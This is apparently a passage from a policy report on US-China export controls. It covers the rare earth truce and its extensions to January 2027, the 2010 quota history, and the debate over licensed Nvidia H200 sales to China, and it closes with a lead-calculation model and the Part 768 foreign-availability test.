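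Two weeks later China announced its broadest controls yet. They would have required a Chinese license for certain goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. A company in Germany selling a $1 million machine to a customer in Texas could have needed Beijing's permission because of $1,000 worth of magnets. China also planned to review any rare earths meant for making advanced chips case by case. CSIS compares the new powers to the American foreign direct product rule, which China had long condemned.

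After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, each government suspended its new rules for a year. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the suspension of the US rule to reduce license applications by 245. That figure understates the concession, because companies that expect a refusal often don't apply. But the US rule mattered little for AI chips, which other rules already covered.

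Washington's later inaction may have been the larger concession. CSIS found that all American export control actions that might affect China had "effectively been paused" since Busan. It adds that allies now worry they will be left enforcing a control alone after Washington has dropped it.

Defenders of the truce can argue that the United States got materials it could not make by giving up a rule it could restore at any time. This is a good argument for a temporary truce if Washington uses the time to find other suppliers. It is weaker if each renewal relieves the pressure on companies to find them.

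### The truce in November 2026

Under BIS's notice suspending the affiliates rule, the rule was due to return automatically on November 10, 2026. At a summit in Washington that September, Trump and Xi agreed to extend the trade truce by two months and to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, according to Reuters' *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026). On November 9, BIS therefore extended the suspension to January 10, 2027.

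China extended the suspension of its October 2025 controls to the same date (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). It also continued to suspend a ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organizations, though exporters still have to apply for licenses to supply them (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026). In the same exchange, China kept some tariffs and special port fees on hold, and the United States did the same with measures against China's shipping industry (Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, 2026).

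A week later the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19 for about an hour. They agreed to draw up an "action plan" for stable relations (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026), but reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology (EconoTimes, *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved*, 2026). A consultant who was in Shenzhen said both sides may prefer to start with easier subjects, such as farm goods (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Trump and Xi expected to meet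 again in Miami in December.

*China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that five days after the Shenzhen meeting, China also extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to January 27. At least in the first week, Beijing did not use mineral restrictions to retaliate for the biggest tightening of American chip controls in Trump's second term. Fear of retaliation may have made Washington more cautious than it needed to be. But Beijing also had reason to wait, because the suspensions would expire in January, when it could reimpose the controls without appearing to break the truce.

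Rhodium Group still expects concern about Chinese retaliation to help keep the United States from fully committing to tighter controls. If neither government renews the truce, the affiliates rule and China's broad rare earth controls will return after January 10, and the ban on gallium and the other materials will follow 17 days later.

### What the truce leaves out

Even if the governments renew the truce, exporters in China will still need licenses for dysprosium, terbium and the other rare earths listed in April 2025. China also still bans exports of dual-use goods to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). An American maker of phone parts may therefore be able to buy Chinese gallium while a maker of missile radars cannot. Fulco's *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall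 Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit* (October 2026) describes continuing disruption to Pentagon and commercial supply chains.

China has also retaliated with other goods despite the truce. In August 2026, it tightened controls on drones and drone parts bound for the United States and barred six American organizations from doing business with Chinese partners. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) reports that the ministry called its response "overall restrained" and blamed American restrictions on Chinese telecommunications firms, drones, routers and other products. China supplies most of the world's small drones, so American buyers would struggle to find substitutes for these too.

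American allies have less protection. In January 2026 China restricted exports to Japan, which processes Chinese rare earths and specialty metals for American industries. In the first two months, Chinese exports of the controlled products to Japan fell by 43 percent, and rare earth shipments by 78 percent, according to CSIS. The drop may partly reflect slow licensing, and Japanese companies could draw on stocks. Still, exports fell steeply even though Japan had spent 15 years trying to depend less on China.

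### The rare earth quotas of 2010

Japan had begun looking for other suppliers after an earlier Chinese restriction. In 2010 China cut its export quota for rare earths by about 40 percent. After a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese patrol ships that year, China also reportedly stopped shipments to Japan for several weeks. By the summer of 2011, several rare earths cost roughly ten times as much as in early 2010.

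*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) examines how industries in other countries responded to China's restrictions on rare earths, using patent and trade data and a measure of how heavily each industry relies on these materials. After the restrictions, innovation related to rare earths surged outside China, and so did exports from the industries that use them most. The restrictions thus helped some of the foreign manufacturers they might have been expected to harm.

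The study's explanation is that rare earths are hard to replace with other inputs. Suppose a $100 motor contains $10 worth of rare earths, and an engineer finds a way to use half as much. That saves $5 a motor. If the price of rare earths rises fivefold, it saves $25, so a company has much more reason to pay for the invention. When the price falls again, the company still has a motor that needs only half as much rare earth. American export controls can spur Chinese innovation in a similar way, though the Chinese quotas raised the price of a raw material, while American controls often cut off the supply of a finished product altogether.

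Demand for electronics and wind turbines was also changing in those years, so it is difficult to attribute the whole surge to the quotas. But the history of supply supports the same conclusion. Japan lent money to the Australian mining company Lynas, and Mountain Pass reopened. China's share of world mining fell from about 97 percent in 2010 to about 70 percent in the mid-2020s. China abandoned the quotas in 2015, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

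China nevertheless kept most of its power. Its mines produced about twice as much rare earth in 2024 as in 2010, and it still refined around 90% of the world's supply. New Western producers struggled once prices fell, and the owner of the Mountain Pass mine went bankrupt in 2015. A supplier that relaxes its restrictions soon enough can therefore bankrupt the competitors that those restrictions created. Jensen Huang makes a similar argument when he says that selling American chips in China would hold back Huawei.

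### How long substitutes will take

After the Busan meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States would end its dependence on Chinese rare earths within one to two years. The renewal of the truce in November 2026 suggests that one year was not enough. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2025 that a new rare earth mine takes eight to ten years to develop and a refinery about five.

Chinese gallium will be easier to replace than Chinese heavy rare earths. An aluminum refinery that handles the right ore can add equipment to recover gallium, and in 2025 the United States, Australia and Japan backed a plan to do this in Western Australia. The plant is meant to produce 100 tons a year, about five times as much gallium metal as American manufacturers use. Heavy rare earths such as dysprosium will take longer to replace, because few deposits outside China and Myanmar contain much of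 them. Lynas began separating dysprosium in Malaysia in 2025, but only in small amounts.

To prevent a repeat of the 2015 bankruptcy, the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which now owns Mountain Pass, in July 2025. It also guaranteed the company $110 a kilogram for its main magnet metals for ten years, nearly twice the market price at the time. If China floods the market and prices fall, the US government pays the difference. MP Materials plans to open a second magnet factory in 2028, which would raise its capacity to 10,000 tons a year. That would cover much of America's most urgent demand but only a small part of the world's, since China alone exported about 58,000 tons of magnets in 2024.

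Under these plans, American buyers should have alternatives for gallium and many magnets by about 2028, though probably not for enough of the heavy rare earths. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain far behind Nvidia then. Washington may therefore gain bargaining power over time, which gives it a reason to keep the truce going for a few years and gives Beijing a reason to use its leverage sooner. But each new Chinese restriction would also make it easier for Western mines and refineries to find investors.

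## Choosing what to restrict: the sale of H200 chips to China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory. Its total processing performance (TPP) is about 6.7 times that of the H20, Nvidia's earlier chip for China. Large sales would add to China's computing power, give Huawei more competition, earn money for Nvidia and reduce the incentive to smuggle chips. A year later, few of the chips Washington has approved have reached mainland China, mainly because Beijing has not let them in.

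### What the January rule allows

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is under both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so the bureau apparently set the TPP limit just above it. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits.

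The exporter must also meet several conditions:

- The processing power it ships to China in a given product cannot exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers in the same product since launch.
- The sales must not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.
- No military or weapons user may own the chips or reach them over a network. The exporter has to list any remote users in China, Russia and six other places.
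- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, inside the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application says.

The first condition caps sales to China at half of American sales, which rules out a new chip made only for China. The second, a promise that exports will leave American supply unaffected, is hard to meet honestly because making more H200s takes high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce everywhere. McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, doubts that an exporter could credibly make this promise, but he also thinks the Commerce Department could hardly prove it knowingly false. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from a think tank that studies AI policy, likewise finds the guidelines tough and the enforcement weak. The laboratory test can catch a mislabeled chip, but BIS has no comparable way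 to check who uses the chip in China.

Another condition conflicts with how Chinese developers release their models. If a buyer rents out its chips, neither the buyer nor its customers may share model weights trained on those chips with anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this condition would stop DeepSeek, which usually publishes its weights, from doing so for a model trained on H200s rented from Alibaba.

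The government collects a share of the revenue through a tariff. The rule does not mention this share, which the Washington think tank FDD (2026) puts at 25 percent. Because the rule eases only exports from the United States, chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan must first be shipped to America, where the importer pays the tariff and the laboratory does its tests. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains this route. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If the tariff applied to the full price, the government received about $600 million, so it now has a financial reason to approve sales that it is supposed to judge on security grounds.

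### How much computing power was at stake

Soon after the rule came out, McGuire estimated that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s in the United States, which would allow about 1 million for China. Those chips would raise the AI computing power that China installs in 2026 by 250 percent over Chinese chips alone. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates a cap of about 890,000 chips and a similar increase in computing power. The Institute for Progress (2026) also expects up to a million chips but puts them at about four times what China could make itself that year, while CNAS (2026) estimates roughly twice.

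These estimates differ mainly in their forecasts of Chinese chip production. McGuire's figure implies production equal to about 400,000 H200s (1,000,000 ÷ 2.5). Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's production alone at 880,000 H100-equivalents, with each H200 counting as one. A million H200s would then add at most 114 percent, less than half of McGuire's increase. That could still more than double China's supply of new chips. The gain would be larger for running finished models, because many of Huawei's chips lack fast memory.

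### What Washington licensed and Beijing accepted

The US government normally keeps license data confidential, but Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 export control law to publish some of it on November 19, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million advanced chips to China, and BIS approved 879,000 from Nvidia and AMD, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). If IAPS is right about the cap, BIS licensed nearly all the chips the rule allowed.

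Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says have ties to the Chinese military. The list does not by itself forbid the sales, but it makes the promise to exclude military users harder to believe.

The records mark the licenses "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). A Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China as of late February (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their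 first deliveries in August but had to keep most of their allowances outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips had already reached China, but they still needed Beijing's import approval.

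The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, that many chips would cost $18 billion, while $2.4 billion would buy only about 80,000. Nvidia may not yet have counted the waiting chips as sold, or the two people may have been wrong. If the figure is right, the chips in Hong Kong equal about eight months of Huawei's production, and Beijing can let them in whenever the shortage on the mainland becomes too harmful.

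On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Huang had resigned the week before, and Washington had released its rule on remote access a day earlier. On November 17 Nvidia also announced a board committee to oversee export controls and national security policy, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

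Washington had not publicly withdrawn the January policy by early December, when Rhodium Group still treated a rollback of the licenses as possible. Congress may act first, since the House's annual defense bill contains the AI Overwatch Act. Mast introduced the act to give Congress a say over such sales.

### The case for withholding the chips

Dario Amodei and others who want to withhold the chips care most about how much computing power China has in the next few years. CFR estimates that 3 million H200s, somewhat fewer than companies asked to ship, would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Those years could be decisive if AI systems start building their own successors.

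The Institute for Progress estimates that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much computing power from chips made in 2026 as China. Unlimited H200 sales would cut this to 1.2 to 6.7 times. Both cases are extreme, since smuggling is substantial and the rule caps sales. But a single company can benefit from far fewer chips. IAPS estimates that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much computing power as xAI's Colossus 2 data center had in March 2026, and that 100,000 could serve more than 800 million users a month.

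Washington also cannot control what happens to the chips in China. IAPS notes that scholars have found dozens of Chinese military tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Even with perfect screening of who uses the chips, the military could still download a model that DeepSeek had trained on them and published.

Opponents also worry that the sales will set a precedent for selling China better chips. McGuire calculates that the same 50 percent formula, applied to Nvidia's GB300 a year later, could allow 2.5 million of those chips and raise China's installations in 2027 by more than 1,000 percent. The rule does not provide for this, because it covers only chips below fixed limits. But experts at the Council on Foreign Relations had warned in December 2025 that China might later ask for Blackwell chips. Feith, a Hudson Institute fellow who testified to Congress in June 2026, pointed out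 that the administration had reversed its position on the H20 and then allowed the much better H200.

### The case for selling them

Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". His argument depends heavily on software. Most AI programmers use CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, and a company that switches to Huawei's chips has to rewrite and retest much of its code. As long as Chinese developers can buy Nvidia's chips, few have a reason to do that work, so Huawei has fewer customers.

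As President Trump's adviser on AI, David Sacks similarly argued that selling China chips a generation or two old would keep the best ones for American developers while making Huawei compete with a better product than its own. Sales could also preserve some leverage, because China would have something to lose if Washington threatened to cut them off. And legal sales compete with smugglers, whose business appeared to shrink when the H20 became legal again in 2025.

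ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) adds that China does not need H200s to compete, because it has about a quarter of the world's computing capacity and a domestic surplus. Epoch AI puts China's share of AI compute much lower, at about 10 percent, and the surplus is hard to reconcile with later prices. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland, roughly three times its price a year before. The claim also fits poorly with the rest of the case for selling, because if China had chips to spare, H200 sales would do little harm but would not make it dependent either.

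Supporters of sales have a stronger argument when they say that withholding the chips also has drawbacks. Washington has already given up most of Nvidia's Chinese market, yet Chinese labs remain only months behind on most public tests. If it gives up those sales for another five years while Huawei improves, the United States could lose China as a customer and still not have a large lead.

### What would show that dependence works

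Huawei cannot currently make enough chips to meet demand, chiefly because it lacks memory. So when Tencent buys an H200, Huawei does not lose a sale, and China has one more chip. H200 sales would start to hurt Huawei once it had chips left over, which could happen around 2028 if China's memory makers expand as Epoch AI expects. That favors withholding chips now and selling them later. Huang's supporters can reply that Chinese programmers will have learned Huawei's tools by then.

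Programmers' choices would help show whether sales create dependence. If sales do create dependence, more new Chinese models should run first, or best, on Nvidia's chips after a period of legal sales than after a ban. Nobody has published this comparison, and too few H200s have reached the mainland to make it for that chip.

Beijing's behavior is the best evidence so far, and it mostly counts against the theory. In July 2026 The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The total might be fewer than 200,000, and officials wanted the companies to give Chinese chips priority for running models. China would thus use American chips where they are hardest to replace and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei. As long as Beijing can ration imports, it can decide how dependent Chinese companies become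 on American chips.

Chinese technology companies still want Nvidia's products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a less powerful product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If the cards arrive and the companies then cut their orders from Huawei, supporters of sales will have much better evidence for their position.

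China's dependence on American chips should also give Washington bargaining power. The 2025 deal that exchanged H20 sales for rare earths suggests that China valued access to these chips, but probably not very much, since Beijing soon discouraged companies from buying the H20.

### A simple calculation of the lead

A rough formula helps to show what the two sides disagree about:

net months of lead gained = delay imposed × (1 − share replaced) − months the rival's own effort is sped up − months lost at home

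As an illustration, suppose a restriction would delay China by 24 months if nothing got around it. Smugglers, data centers abroad and foreign suppliers undo half of that delay. Chinese industry develops its own product six months sooner because of the restriction, and American companies fall two months behind where they would have been because they have less income:

24 × (1 − 0.5) − 6 − 2 = 4 months gained

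If the share replaced is three-quarters, the result changes sign:

24 × (1 − 0.75) − 6 − 2 = −2, or 2 months lost

The break-even point is two-thirds. These inputs are invented, and nobody has measured them well for AI chips. The formula also adds up months that may fall years apart. A delay in 2027 and a stronger Huawei in 2032 cancel out in the formula, but someone who expects the next two years to be decisive would not treat them as equal.

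The "share replaced" is a share of the delay, and replacing a given share of the missing chips undoes a larger share of the delay. If a leading country's computing power grows 2.5 times a year, a country 24 months behind has 1 ÷ 2.5², or 16 percent, of the leader's computing power. If smugglers and others supply half of the missing 84 percent, it has 58 percent, and its lag falls to ln(1 ÷ 0.58) ÷ ln 2.5 years, or about seven months. That would undo 70 percent of the delay. With the other figures unchanged, the restriction would shorten the United States' lead by about a month.

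### Comparing the alternatives

In the first illustration, denial gains four months. The table shows what other policies would need to achieve to match it.

| Policy | Assumptions | Needed for a four-month gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sell older chips, and China's own effort slows | Half of delay replaced, no speed-up, nothing lost at home | 8 months' delay from withholding newer chips |
| Sell older chips, and China's effort continues | Half of delay replaced, 6-month speed-up, nothing lost at home | 20 months' delay from withholding newer chips |
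| Rent chips to China under supervision | Nothing replaced, 6-month speed-up, nothing lost at home | 10 months' delay |
| Control equipment instead of chips | 24-month delay, 6-month speed-up, 2 months lost at home | At most half of delay replaced |
| Invest faster at home | No restriction | American progress 4 months faster |

The argument over the H200 is largely about which of the first two rows is right. If the sales doubled China's computing power, they would provide the equivalent of about nine months' growth at 2.5 times a year. Withholding only the newer chips would then still delay China by 15 months, well above the 8 months needed in the first row but short of the 20 in the second. Selling would delay China as much as denying the chips if it reduced the speed-up of China's own effort from six months to three and a half. Beijing's rationing suggests that selling reduces it by much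 less, though officials might relax if they trusted the supply to last.

Supervised renting would give Washington more control than selling, because an American cloud company can monitor a Chinese customer and cut it off. The January rule encouraged selling instead, since it kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers abroad. McGuire calls this double-edged, because it protects American cloud companies from competition but ensures that the chips go to China itself. The November rule on remote access leaves room for supervised renting because BIS will judge applications case by case.

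However, a company that rents the newest chips for a month can download the trained model and keep using it even if its access is later cut off. Renting may therefore impose much less than ten months' delay unless Washington also limits the size of each job. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for organizations that want to get around shipment controls. Supervision would have to include thorough checks of customers' identities, and Chinese companies with sensitive data might refuse to use an American provider.

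Controlling equipment while selling chips would suit Huang's strategy well, because China will depend on Nvidia only as long as its own factories cannot replace it. In the short run, this would not slow Chinese AI. The 24 months in the table is a delay in China's chipmaking, and it would delay AI only if Washington later stopped selling chips. The share replaced also depends on foreign toolmakers, whose exports to China jumped after the American controls. Feith testified that the White House's July 2025 AI plan called for tighter controls on equipment and its key subsystems, and for allies to match American rules instead of filling the gap. Neither had happened by June 2026.

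Faster investment in the United States gives China no new reason to replace American products, but Chinese labs learn from American research, so they would share some of the gain. American developers are also held back less by money than by shortages of memory, factory capacity and electricity. Because Nvidia is sold out, refusing to sell H200s to China may not slow American companies at all, in which case the gain in the first illustration would be six months instead of four.

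The US government could combine these policies by withholding the newest chips, renting out older ones under supervision, tightening equipment controls with its allies, and easing the limits on American power plants and memory factories.

### The foreign-availability test

US export law has its own test for whether other suppliers would replace a restricted product. Under Part 768 of the export regulations, a product has "foreign availability" if the restricted country can actually get it from a source outside the United States, with comparable quality and in large enough quantities to make the US control ineffective. A company or an industry committee can claim foreign availability, and BIS investigates the claim with other departments. If the product passes the test, the government generally has to lift the control. The president can keep the control on national security grounds, but then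 the government must try to persuade the other suppliers' governments to restrict the product too.

American toolmakers used this procedure in 2014 for plasma etching machines, which carve patterns into silicon. They argued that Chinese factories could already buy such machines at home. BIS agreed in 2015, citing the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, and removed the control. It has since restricted some advanced etching machines again. The case shows that a "foreign" source can be a company in the restricted country itself, so Huawei's chips could in principle count.

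However, the procedure appears not to cover AI chips. It applies to products that BIS restricts for "national security", and BIS restricts these chips under a different legal heading, "regional stability". That choice is odd, because the January rule's stated purpose is to protect national security.

A more limited test does apply to exports for advanced Chinese chip factories. BIS reviews an application case by case if a foreign-made product performs the same function and does not need a license under the same controls. An American company that wants to sell a wafer-cleaning machine, for example, could cite a Japanese machine that does the same job. This test is easier to pass because it has no quality or quantity requirement, but an exporter that passes it gets only a case-by-case review. The American company could no longer cite the Japanese machine if Washington extended its controls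 to it.

The H200 would probably fail the Part 768 test even if the test applied. Reuters reports that Chinese chips do not yet match it, and Huawei cannot make enough of its existing chips. The H20 is a closer case because Huawei's Ascend 950 does 8-bit arithmetic about three times as fast as the H20 does, so the H20 might fail only on quantity.

For emerging technologies, the 2018 law directs officials to consider what other countries are developing, how a control would affect American development and whether the control would work. The Part 768 test is more precise, but it covers only products a country can get today and leaves out suppliers that a control may help create.
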